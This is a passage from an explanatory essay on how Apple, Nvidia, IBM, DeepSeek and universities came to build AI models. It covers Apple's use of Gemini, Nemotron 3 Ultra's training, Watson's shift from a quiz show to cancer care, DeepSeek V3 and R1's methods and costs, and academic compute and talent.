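Apple's new server model is almost certainly much better than the old one, but the graders who compared them worked for Apple, and the old model was weak. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an independent study, found the old model well behind Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, so the new one could beat it easily and still be far from the frontier. In the study's tests with five worked examples per question, the old model also scored noticeably worse than Apple had reported, although another way of prompting it brought the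 results closer to Apple's.

The figures also don't measure how much Google helped. Between the two generations, Apple greatly increased the scale of pretraining, expanded reinforcement learning, revised the server model's design and began using Gemini's outputs. Any of these could have produced much of the gain. To isolate Google's contribution, Apple would have to train the same model twice, with and without Google's help. It may well have done something like this before signing, but it hasn't published the results. In June it promised standard test results in a later technical report.

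### Did Apple fail, or was it right to buy?

There is a strong case that Apple's effort to build its own models failed. Apple spent seven years under an AI chief hired from Google, announced features that depended on its own models, missed the release date, and then publicly called a competitor's technology the best foundation for its own. Tim Cook, then chief executive, had lost confidence in the AI leadership by early 2025, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 9to5Mac. He put Mike Rockwell, who had led the Vision Pro headset, in charge of Siri.

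The defence of Apple's approach is that it never needed to build the leading models itself. Several labs now have similarly capable models, so a phone company can let them compete, much as it does with makers of screens and memory chips. Apple has worked with OpenAI and Google in turn, and it lets app developers choose between its own models and others such as Claude. It reportedly pays Google $1 billion a year, less than 1% of what Meta plans to spend on equipment in 2026. Apple's executives had reportedly been waiting for AI computing and talent to get cheaper, and expected most everyday uses to move onto devices eventually.

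Apple's work on models up to 2025 is better described as failure than as thrift. In 2024 it tried to run the personal features on its own models and couldn't. Buying from Google was then a sensible response, but Apple's low spending looks wise only because Google was willing to sell.

Apple also depends on Google more than the comparison with screens suggests. A developer can swap Claude for Gemini in an app fairly easily, but Apple would need much longer to replace Google, which helped build a whole family of its models, supplied the training chips and hosts the largest model. Google also competes with Apple through Android. Apple reportedly plans to reduce its dependence by shrinking partners' models to run on its own hardware. That would draw on its strengths in phones and chips, but it would still need someone else to make the next large model.

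### Staff losses and a new chief executive

To judge and adapt another company's models, Apple needs researchers who could plausibly have built them, but such researchers keep leaving. Ruoming Pang, who led its foundation models team and co-wrote the pruning paper, went to Meta in July 2025, reportedly for more than $200 million over several years. MacDailyNews' *Latest blow to Apple* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four more researchers had left by the end of January, two of them for Meta, and that Stuart Bowers, a senior Siri executive, had gone to Google DeepMind.

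Apple has also recruited AI leaders from other firms. When Giannandrea stepped down in December 2025, Apple put Subramanya in charge of its models, AI research and safety evaluation (Apple, 2025). Subramanya had spent 16 years at Google, where he led engineering for the Gemini assistant, and had then worked briefly at Microsoft. Rockwell, who runs Siri, may give up that role in 2027, and Rechsteiner (2026), in *Bericht*, expects Subramanya to take over part of it.

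John Ternus, previously Apple's head of hardware, succeeded Cook on 1 September 2026. In November Bloomberg reported that he had told Federighi in a private meeting to move faster and be more ambitious (Quintet, *Apple's New CEO Isn't Satisfied With Siri's AI Progress*, 2026). Ternus was reportedly frustrated that rivals already had assistants that could work on their own. Days earlier he had sounded more cautious in public, saying that Siri would not get such abilities until Apple could be sure users understood the risks (AppleInsider, *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them*, 2026).

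The private account comes from unnamed sources, and the two positions are compatible, since a chief executive can want both faster work and a careful release. But Apple built its Cloud Pro model for that kind of independent work, and Cloud Pro runs in Google's data centres. If Federighi does what Ternus reportedly wants, Apple will probably depend more on Google for the next few years.

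## Nvidia, IBM and DeepSeek: entering AI from chips, business computing and trading

Apple designs excellent processors but trained its models on chips it rented from Google. Nvidia can use its own chips, which most AI developers also train on. It started in 1993 by designing graphics chips for computer games. IBM had sold machines and services to businesses for a century when it began promoting its quiz-playing program as an adviser to cancer doctors. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund.

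### Why game chips suit neural networks

A typical screen has about two million pixels, and a game may redraw them 60 times a second. Each pixel needs much the same short calculation with different numbers, and most can be calculated independently of the others. A graphics chip therefore has thousands of simple arithmetic units, where an ordinary processor has a few sophisticated ones. To place an object in the scene, the chip multiplies the coordinates of each corner by a matrix, a small table of numbers that represents the viewpoint.

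A layer of a neural network also multiplies matrices, but much larger ones. If *A* holds the inputs and *B* the weights, each entry of the result is

$$C_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}A_{ik}B_{kj}$$

No entry of *C* depends on any other, so thousands of arithmetic units can work at once. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations but only 34 million input numbers, because each number is used in 4,096 multiplications. Fetching a number from memory takes much longer than multiplying it, so this reuse keeps the arithmetic units busy.

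Until 2006, scientists who wanted the speed of a graphics chip had to write their problem as a drawing task, with numbers stored as the colours of an image. Nvidia's CUDA software, announced that November, let them write in a version of the common programming language C instead. Programmers write the instructions for one element, and the chip runs thousands of copies at once, in groups that share a small, fast memory. CUDA ran on ordinary gaming cards, so a Toronto student could train AlexNet in a bedroom. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford had already reported training some networks up to 70 times faster on a graphics chip than on a dual-core processor.

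Nvidia was partly lucky, because it did not create CUDA for neural networks, which few people used in 2006. But it followed up quickly, releasing cuDNN, a library of tuned code for neural networks, in 2014 and adding circuits that multiply small matrices in one step from 2017. In 2020 it completed its purchase of Mellanox, which made equipment for linking servers, for about $7 billion. A competitor can match the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips and still lack the software that researchers have used for years. Google could avoid this problem with its TPU because it wrote most of the programs that ran on the chip.

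Stanford HAI put the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with over 60% from Nvidia. Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading chips. Analysts inferred these figures from revenue, financial disclosures and industry reports. The total is probably too low because some data had not yet arrived. It rose by only 3% in the last quarter of 2025, after rising by more than 30% in each of the previous two quarters.

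### Nvidia's own models

Nvidia has been building language models under the name Nemotron for years. Some were modified versions of other companies' models, such as Llama Nemotron Super, which began as Meta's Llama. NVIDIA's *Build More Accurate and Efficient AI Agents* presents this as a strength, saying the family enhances the best open models. For the next generation, Nvidia did the pretraining itself. It also promised in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) to release the weights, the training software and all the data it had the right to share.

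The largest model of that generation, Nemotron 3 Ultra, came out in June 2026. It is a mixture of experts with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active at a time. Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 6.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the 6*ND* rule, slightly more than Microsoft's MAI Thinking 1.

Nvidia did most of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers. Ignoring its sign, a 4-bit number can take only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The software gives each small block of numbers its own scaling factor so that these values cover the block's range. It also rounds the corrections to the weights up or down at random, so that rounding errors tend to cancel out. As a check, engineers switched parts of the run to 16-bit numbers and found that the loss differed by less than 0.4% on average. Nvidia designs the circuits that handle these numbers, and that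 experience clearly helped.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's technical report, describes two occasions during training when the loss began to rise instead of fall. The first came after about 8 trillion tokens. Engineers had started adding up some corrections in a 16-bit format to speed up communication between chips, and the smallest corrections were lost to rounding. The engineers went back to an earlier copy of the model and restored the 32-bit format, and the run recovered.

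The second failure came at around 16 trillion tokens, and higher precision did not fix it. The engineers studied the model's internals and "could not find a smoking gun". They returned to a copy from about 15 trillion tokens, started reducing the size of each adjustment to the weights, and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens. The company that knows most about the chips had to work around a training failure it couldn't explain. Other labs may well have had similar failures and not disclosed them.

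Nvidia took much of its post-training material for Nemotron from other developers' open-weight models. To teach Nemotron to work by typing commands into a computer, it collected about 370,000 conversations in which DeepSeek-V3.2 did this kind of work. DeepSeek (2025) had advertised that model as built for agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Nvidia also used models from Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek's models in federal civilian purchasing. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, ask whether the order will also cover Nemotron, given how heavily Nvidia has relied on DeepSeek.

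Artificial Analysis has scored Nemotron 3 Ultra on two versions of its index. The later version is much harder, so the scores can only be compared within a row.

| | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Best released open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 47.7 | 53.9 (Kimi K2.6) | 61 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Late 2026 | 12 | 32 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and GLM-5.3) | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

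In June, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was the best open-weight model from the United States, well ahead of Google's Gemma 4 31B at 39.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026). The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model* reports that it was also very fast, with one provider running it at more than 300 tokens a second, compared with 50 to 100 for similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. But on the harder tests it fell well below the median of 24 for large open-weight models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*. It scored 1.1% on a demanding programming test and zero on a test of scientific research tasks.

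Nvidia may not want to lead in AI models. Its largest customers are the labs and cloud companies it would compete against, and it can't sell them a chip it is using to train Nemotron. A good free model gives other businesses a reason to buy Nvidia's chips, even if the model isn't the best. Nvidia's low ranking is therefore weak evidence of what it could do if it tried, as Microsoft's was while its contract limited the models it could train.

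Nvidia's emphasis on efficiency in its newer models also suggests different goals. By its own account in Dotson (2026), *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*, its mid-sized model of October 2026 matches its largest ones at a fifth of the size. On 1 December, Nvidia announced that Nemotron 4 would arrive in early 2027 and again promised the best efficiency in its class. Nvidia's knowledge of chips has helped it make models that are fast and cheap to run, but not yet the most capable ones. Nvidia still relies on other developers' models for some of its own models' capabilities.

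### Watson wins a quiz

In February 2011, IBM's Watson system played the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful contestants. Over two games it won $77,147, compared with $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. IBM researchers led by David Ferrucci had been working on Watson since 2007. It ran on 90 servers and used a stored library of books, encyclopaedias, news articles and other texts, with no internet connection during the show.

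Ferrucci and his colleagues described the method in *Building Watson* (2010). The program first analysed the clue to work out what kind of thing the answer should be, such as a person or a city. It then searched its library in several ways and collected perhaps a few hundred candidate answers. For each candidate it looked for supporting evidence, which dozens of separate small programs scored. One might check whether the dates fitted, and another whether a passage used the same words as the clue. A final step combined the scores into an estimate of the probability that the candidate was right, in a form such as

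$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_nx_n)}}$$

Here the *x*'s are the scores and the *β*'s are weights that the system learned from old clues with known answers. Watson pressed the buzzer only if the best candidate's probability was high enough. In the final round of the first game, when every player had to answer, it answered Toronto in the category "U.S. Cities", but the right answer was Chicago. Watson had given Toronto a low probability and had bet only $947.

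The quiz suited this method well because the team could test every change within hours on thousands of old clues, each with one agreed answer. IBM researchers also found that about 95% of the answers in a sample of clues were titles of Wikipedia articles, which gave the program a ready-made list of possible answers.

### Watson in the hospital

Within days of the broadcast, IBM announced plans to use Watson in medicine. In 2012 it began working with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, on a product that would recommend treatments. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Houston, announced in 2013 that it would use Watson in a programme aimed at ending cancer. IBM also spent about $4 billion buying companies that held health data or made medical software.

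MD Anderson stopped its Watson project after spending $62 million, without having used the system to treat patients. A University of Texas audit in 2016 found problems with how the hospital had chosen and paid its contractors. The hospital had also moved to a new medical records system that Watson did not work with. The auditors said they were not judging the science, so their audit is better evidence of poor management than of flaws in the AI.

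Several hospitals compared recommendations from Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Sloan Kettering, with their own doctors' choices. At a hospital in Bangalore, the treatments it rated as recommended or acceptable included the doctors' choice in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. At a South Korean hospital, the figure for colon cancer was 66%. A Chinese study found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer but only 12% for stomach cancer, partly because Chinese doctors used different drugs and guidelines from American ones. These studies measured agreement with doctors, which is much easier to measure than benefit to patients. A program that always copied the local doctors would score 100% without improving anyone's treatment. When the medical news site STAT investigated in 2017, IBM had not published a study of how the product affected patients.

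STAT reported in 2018 that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations by Watson for Oncology. Doctors had trained the system largely on a small number of hypothetical patients for each cancer. STAT found no report that it had harmed anyone. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell its health data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. Press reports put the price at just over $1 billion, about a quarter of what IBM had paid for the companies that went into the business.

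Watson's success depended on a supply of questions with known answers, which medicine does not have. Specialists disagree about the right treatment, and the result may take years to appear and still not show what another treatment would have done. IBM got around this by training Watson on Sloan Kettering's advice, but the system could then at best reproduce one hospital's preferences. Patients' records are also full of abbreviations, contradictions and gaps, while quiz clues are short and carefully edited. In the quiz, Watson could stay silent when unsure, but silence is of little use to a doctor with a difficult case.

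IBM's skill in searching text and its contacts with large customers carried over to medicine, but its method of checking whether the system was right did not. The publicity from the quiz probably made that harder to notice. IBM may also have tried too early, since the pipeline of small programs that won the quiz was close to the best available in 2011, and neural networks replaced most methods of that kind within a decade. Even so, a company that understood how different medicine was from the quiz could have run a trial on patient outcomes before selling the product around the world.

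IBM still develops AI, including Granite, a family of mostly small open-weight models. In Stanford HAI's count of notable models from 2014 to 2025, IBM isn't among the top twenty organisations, although Salesforce, a younger business software company, is.

### A hedge fund with ten thousand chips

Liang Wenfeng, an engineer who studied at Zhejiang University, co-founded the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer in the mid-2010s. Such funds use programs to choose their trades, and High-Flyer soon began using neural networks to predict prices. In 2021 it built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, before the United States restricted exports of the A100 to China in October 2022.

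High-Flyer's engineers built their cluster from cheaper components with slower links between chips, then wrote their own communication software to compensate. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, a 2024 paper, reports that the cluster came close to the performance of Nvidia's standard servers at about half the cost. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 with these chips, some of these engineers and High-Flyer's profits, so he didn't need outside investors who might have demanded a product.

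Most of DeepSeek's researchers trained in China. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied the researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. Of the 201 whose careers they could trace, more than half had only ever studied and worked in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Liang told Chinese interviewers that he preferred recent graduates to people with long experience. xAI, by contrast, started with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. DeepSeek's success suggests that a lab can develop much of the expertise it needs from published papers and its own experiments, if it has enough chips to run them.

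DeepSeek also had more people to choose from than it would have a few years earlier. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, 69% of authors at a leading AI conference who had taken their first degree in China worked in that country in 2025, up from 57% in 2022.

### How V3 and R1 worked

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Most of its unusual features save memory, arithmetic or communication.

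One of them concerns attention. A Transformer that is writing an answer normally keeps the key and value of every earlier token, and for long texts these fill the chip's memory. V3 stores a much shorter list of numbers and rebuilds the keys and values from it:

$$c=W^{D}h,\qquad k=W^{K}c,\qquad v=W^{V}c$$

Here *h* is the model's internal description of a token, *c* is the short list, and the *W*'s are learned matrices. For each token in each layer, V3 keeps 512 numbers for *c* and 64 for the token's position. Storing all the keys and values separately would take 32,768, or 57 times as many.

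V3 is also a mixture of experts, which works badly if the router keeps choosing the same few experts. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but the penalty can interfere with learning. DeepSeek instead gave each expert's score a small adjustment that affects only whether the router chooses that expert. During training, the adjustment is raised for underused experts and lowered for overused ones.

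DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed with slower connections than the H100 to meet the export rules. To keep the slower connections from holding up training, DeepSeek's engineers had the chips exchange one batch of data while calculating on another, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for communication. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. High-Flyer's engineers were already solving very similar problems before DeepSeek existed.

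R1, released in January 2025, added reasoning. DeepSeek first took the base model behind V3 and gave it problems with answers that a program could check, mostly in mathematics and coding. For each problem the model wrote a group of *G* attempts. Each attempt *i* received a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, mainly for being correct, and the training program compared it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

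The program made attempts with a positive *A* more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each correct attempt has an *A* of +1.73 and each wrong one has an *A* of −0.58. Common alternatives train a second large model to estimate how well an attempt should do. Using the group average instead makes that model unnecessary.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, was given no human examples of reasoning after pretraining, but its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers mixed languages and were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand readable examples, repeated the reinforcement learning and then added other kinds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, about the same as OpenAI's o1, which had appeared in a preview version four months earlier.

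### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives the computing time for the final training run and multiplies it by an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

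The pretraining figure is plausible. By the 6*ND* rule, V3 needed about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Each chip would therefore have done about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of an H800's maximum 16-bit speed. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model. That total is higher mainly because all 405 billion of the model's parameters are active for every token.

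The report says the total leaves out earlier research and experiments on the design, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The 2,048 H800s used for the run would have cost tens of millions of dollars, and DeepSeek had others. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the computing cost of turning the V3 base model into R1 at $294,000. Many news reports misleadingly compared the $5.6 million computing cost of one training run with other labs' total budgets.

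DeepSeek may also have made a saving by distilling OpenAI's models, which means training its own models on their outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of this. DeepSeek's researchers later said in *Nature* that they had not deliberately trained V3's base model on such outputs, though the web pages they collected contained some text written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't settle the question without the training data. Distillation would not explain the savings in memory and communication, which came from techniques that other developers have since checked and adopted.

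### DeepSeek in late 2026

DeepSeek has continued to release efficient open-weight models. V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, has 552 billion parameters, of which only 16 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek said the model beat Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026).

Outside results for the October update are less favorable. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 32, tied with GLM-5.3 for first among models with released weights but 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, scored 36. DeepSeek came closest to the leaders in programming, with 28% against 46% for the best model. In scientific research tasks it scored 13% against 63%. It had also lost its clear lead in China, where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, though Moonshot had not yet released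 the weights.

DeepSeek remains very strong on price. Brand and Lambert write that its new model dominates a programming test on performance relative to cost. They also cite estimates that DeepSeek earns gross margins of up to 90%, thanks to the software it uses to run its models. It published that software in October.

DeepSeek no longer relies only on the hedge fund's money. In November, TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* cited foreign press reports that DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in a second funding round led by the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

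Trading gave DeepSeek the ability to get a lot of work out of a limited number of chips, as well as the chips themselves and the money to experiment. Knowledge of financial markets seems to have contributed almost nothing to the models. Chips and money alone weren't enough, since Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had plenty of both when R1 appeared. On the October figures, DeepSeek's model scores higher than Nvidia's largest with less than a third as many active parameters. The comparison is slightly unfair to Nvidia because DeepSeek's model is four months newer, but Nvidia had a much greater advantage in chips than High-Flyer did.

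### The companies that nobody remembers

These three companies are famous because of how their work turned out. DeepSeek became known outside the field when R1 matched o1, and hardly anyone wrote about hedge funds as builders of AI before that. Many other quantitative funds employ strong programmers and own a lot of computing hardware, but most have never released a language model. The public story would be much the same whether DeepSeek was the only fund to try or the only one of twenty to succeed. But if nineteen others had failed, a hedge fund's skills would look like poor preparation for building AI, while a single attempt would be too little to judge by.

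Counting only Nvidia would also make expertise in chips look like a much safer route into AI than it has been. Intel and the British company Graphcore both had experienced chip designers. But Intel bought the AI chip start-up Nervana in 2016 and gave up Nervana's main products less than four years later. Graphcore raised about $700 million to build AI processors before SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for less than that.

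The public also hears about only some failures. Millions of people saw Watson win on television, so its problems in hospitals were news. A less famous company whose medical software disappointed its customers would probably have dropped the product without anyone commissioning a study. The count also depends on when it is made. In 2010 Nvidia looked like a games company with an expensive sideline in scientific computing, while IBM was a few months from its greatest success in AI.

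## Universities: most of the papers, almost none of the leading models

Universities trained most of the researchers whom DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI hired, and they still write most of the field's papers. But universities working without a company produced only one of the 95 notable models of 2025.

### Who writes the papers

Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2013. Academia produced 68.1% of them, government institutions 12.4%, industry 11.5% and nonprofits 4.6%. These shares exclude papers for which the database did not record the authors' employers. There could be many such papers, since the database had no country for 39% of the total.

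Citations are a better guide to influence than a simple count of papers, which gives a student's first paper the same weight as the one that introduced the Transformer. By this measure, industry's influence has fallen. Companies produced 17 of the 100 most cited AI publications of 2021 and 19 of those from 2022, but only six of those from 2024. The drop is surprising because companies were building nearly all the leading models by then.

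Part of the explanation is that Stanford HAI puts papers that companies and universities write together in a separate category. Google had authors on seven of the top 100 papers of 2024, more than the six credited to industry as a whole, and Microsoft had authors on five. The 2024 papers have also had little time to collect citations, so the list will change.

Companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Yamauchi and Katsurai examined 20,549 papers from two large conferences. The share written jointly by companies and universities rose from about 2017, peaked around 2020 or 2021, and then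 fell. This is only indirect evidence that companies are publishing less, because they measured joint work rather than everything companies publish.

Industry also has a larger share of research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 6,500 papers on these models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Of these papers, 22% had a senior author who worked for a company, and Google and Microsoft each had more papers than any university.

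The fall from 19 to six is therefore weak evidence that universities overtook companies in research. A company that found a better way to train a model in 2024 had good reason to keep it secret, while a professor with the same idea needed to publish it. The 68.1% does show that universities supply most of the public knowledge about AI, including knowledge that companies use.

### How long Harvard would need

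Harvard's Kempner Institute has one of the largest academic clusters in the United States. The cluster has 1,144 Nvidia chips, including 384 H100s and 424 newer H200s, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, paid for the institute with a $500 million gift.

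Suppose that the cluster had 1,100 H100s, that each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, and that Harvard used all of them to train one frontier model. The leading labs no longer publish how much compute they use, so the size of the training run has to be an assumption too. With 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 80 times as many as Microsoft used for MAI Thinking 1, the time needed is

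$$t=\frac{5\times10^{26}}{1{,}100\times4\times10^{14}}\approx1.1\times10^{9}\ \text{seconds}\approx36\ \text{years}$$

If the true figure is half as large, the run would still take 18 years. Older or smaller models are much more manageable. The last column below assumes 96 chips, the most that Kempner's standard rules allow one account. Several researchers may share an account, but a single user can have only up to 16 chips.

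| Training run | Operations | On 1,100 chips | On 96 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 8 days | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 months | 2.7 years |
| Assumed frontier model | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 36 years | about 410 years |

Harvard could, in theory, repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in three months. But every other researcher would have to stop work during that time, and the team would have no chips for the experiments that come before such a run. In a company, the people who run the cluster can put one model ahead of everything else. A university has hundreds of researchers with their own projects and grants, and few would agree to set them aside for one model.

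In October 2026 Harvard was considering spending about $25 million on a second cluster of similar size, open to the whole university. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the Kempner Institute, called this a "significant investment for academia" and said demand for chips at Harvard was "essentially infinite". Meta plans to spend an average of more than $25 million every two hours on buildings and equipment in 2026.

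### Four chips and five months

Most academics have far less computing power than Harvard. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more from a cloud company.

Hao and colleagues found the same number in published work, where accepted papers on foundation models used a median of four chips. The mean was 46 because a few projects used many more. A typical project lasted about five months. Four H100s running for that long would do about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a tenth of the number used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

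Only one paper in six stated how many chips its authors had used, so the researchers also surveyed 229 first authors. Where the two figures could be compared, 46% of authors had used more chips than their paper reported and 15% had used fewer. Some had not counted experiments left out of the paper. The median project in the survey had about four contributors, so teams, like clusters, were typically small.

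Just 13% of the papers were about pretraining, the only stage that took significantly more chips than the others. Nearly half studied how to run finished models or what those models can do, and over a third studied post-training. A university group can do a lot of research with four chips if a company has already paid for the pretraining. The model used most in the papers was Meta's open-weight Llama.

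A survey of finished papers can't show that four chips are enough. Researchers choose questions they can answer with the chips they have, so the survey misses projects that nobody started for lack of chips. Hao and colleagues also found that papers backed by more computing power tended to get more citations. Well-funded groups have other advantages, such as famous senior authors, so the chips may not be the cause of the extra citations.

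The gap between universities is also widening. Allen and Taufer report that in the latest year of a survey of American computing departments with doctoral programmes, annual research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile but hardly changed at the 25th. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of computing research in the United States, made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year with roughly the same total budget.

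### Where new PhDs go

In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry, and by 2020 about 70% did. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published these figures in 2023 in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*. They also found that companies were hiring about eight times as many AI professors as in 2006, and that industry's share of the largest models had grown from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They worried that companies would set the direction of research and leave few people to work on questions that have public but not commercial value.

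More recent data shows a partial reversal in where new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada take their first jobs. The data comes from a survey that Stanford HAI uses.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 |

The share of graduates going into industry fell from 77% to 65%, because 66 of the 80 additional graduates in 2024 went into academia. Stanford HAI's summary says the share stayed flat, but it was the number that did. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) gives 70.7% for industry in 2022, apparently because it also counts graduates who were unemployed or gave other answers. The 2024 figure on what seems to be the same basis is 62.75%, so the share fell on either count.

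Stanford HAI sees this as a challenge to the idea of an academic brain drain. That seems too optimistic for a change of 66 people in two years. The number going to industry may have stopped growing because technology companies cut back hiring in 2023. The table also doesn't separate permanent posts from temporary research jobs, and it ends before Meta began offering pay packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Most importantly, it covers only first jobs, so it leaves out professors who leave in mid-career.

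American and Canadian universities had 6,683 computing faculty in 2024–25, including postdoctoral researchers, and expected to have 7,501 two years later. If those plans hold, universities will have plenty of people teaching computing. But they may still have fewer who have recently worked on a large model, the people companies pay most to hire.

### Who will understand AI well enough to govern it

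In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas worry more about losing expertise in governing AI than in building it. They have watched friends and colleagues leave for what they call the "Silicon Tower". People inside the labs can use models months before the public does. Chandar and Frazier argue that society risks losing the expertise to govern what the labs build if professors and students keep moving to them.

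Researchers still have good reason to move to a lab. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay on careers, points out that labs give researchers frontier models, compute and the software to work with them. A lab may be the only place where someone can test whether a safeguard works on the newest model. On this view, a professor could do more to make a lab's products safer by joining it than by criticising them from a campus. But she would also have shares in the company and a confidentiality agreement, both of which make public criticism harder.

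Some months earlier, Simon Chesterman and Loy Hui Chieh of the National University of Singapore had offered a different answer in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They accept that universities can't compete at the frontier and advise them not to try. They want universities to do three jobs that companies do badly: judge the quality of research, keep records of where data and results came from, and act as a counterweight to private interests, including by independently auditing the models that scientists use.

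Their proposal doesn't solve the problem of access. They acknowledge that universities find it increasingly hard to inspect or reproduce proprietary models, and an auditor who can't do either has to trust the company. They also see a risk that young researchers will learn to prompt closed systems without mastering the underlying methods. That risk would grow if a university stopped building models altogether.

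The dispute depends on what a person needs to know to govern AI. A law professor can work out who should pay for a harmful answer without having trained a model. Judging whether an unreleased model is safe requires recent knowledge of that model, which only the lab can provide. Keeping more professors at Stanford would not give them that knowledge, so Chandar and Frazier's remedy works only if outsiders also get access to such models. But their warning still matters, because access would be of little use if nobody outside the labs could interpret the findings.

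Nonprofits are also an alternative to the labs. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, observes that safety research has moved to both AI companies and nonprofits, which have more resources than universities and can move faster. A researcher who leaves a university for an independent nonprofit may still do as much for public oversight, but will probably train fewer students.

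### Public computers

Governments have tried to narrow the compute gap by buying or borrowing computers for researchers to share. The American version is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF began as a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and donations from technology companies. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 research teams and educators from all 50 states in its first two and a half years.

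In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre is working out how a permanent version will operate. In 2023 a government task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for NAIRR. Even if the centre spent its whole award on chips, it could buy only about 1,500 at the price Harvard expects to pay.

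Free computing doesn't automatically reach the researchers with the fewest resources. According to Allen and Taufer, researchers at US universities in the highest category of research activity made up about 71% of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Those universities also employ many of the researchers who need large computers, so these figures don't prove unfairness. But a professor with a heavy teaching load and no technical staff will struggle to write a strong application, and to use the computer if she is given time on it.

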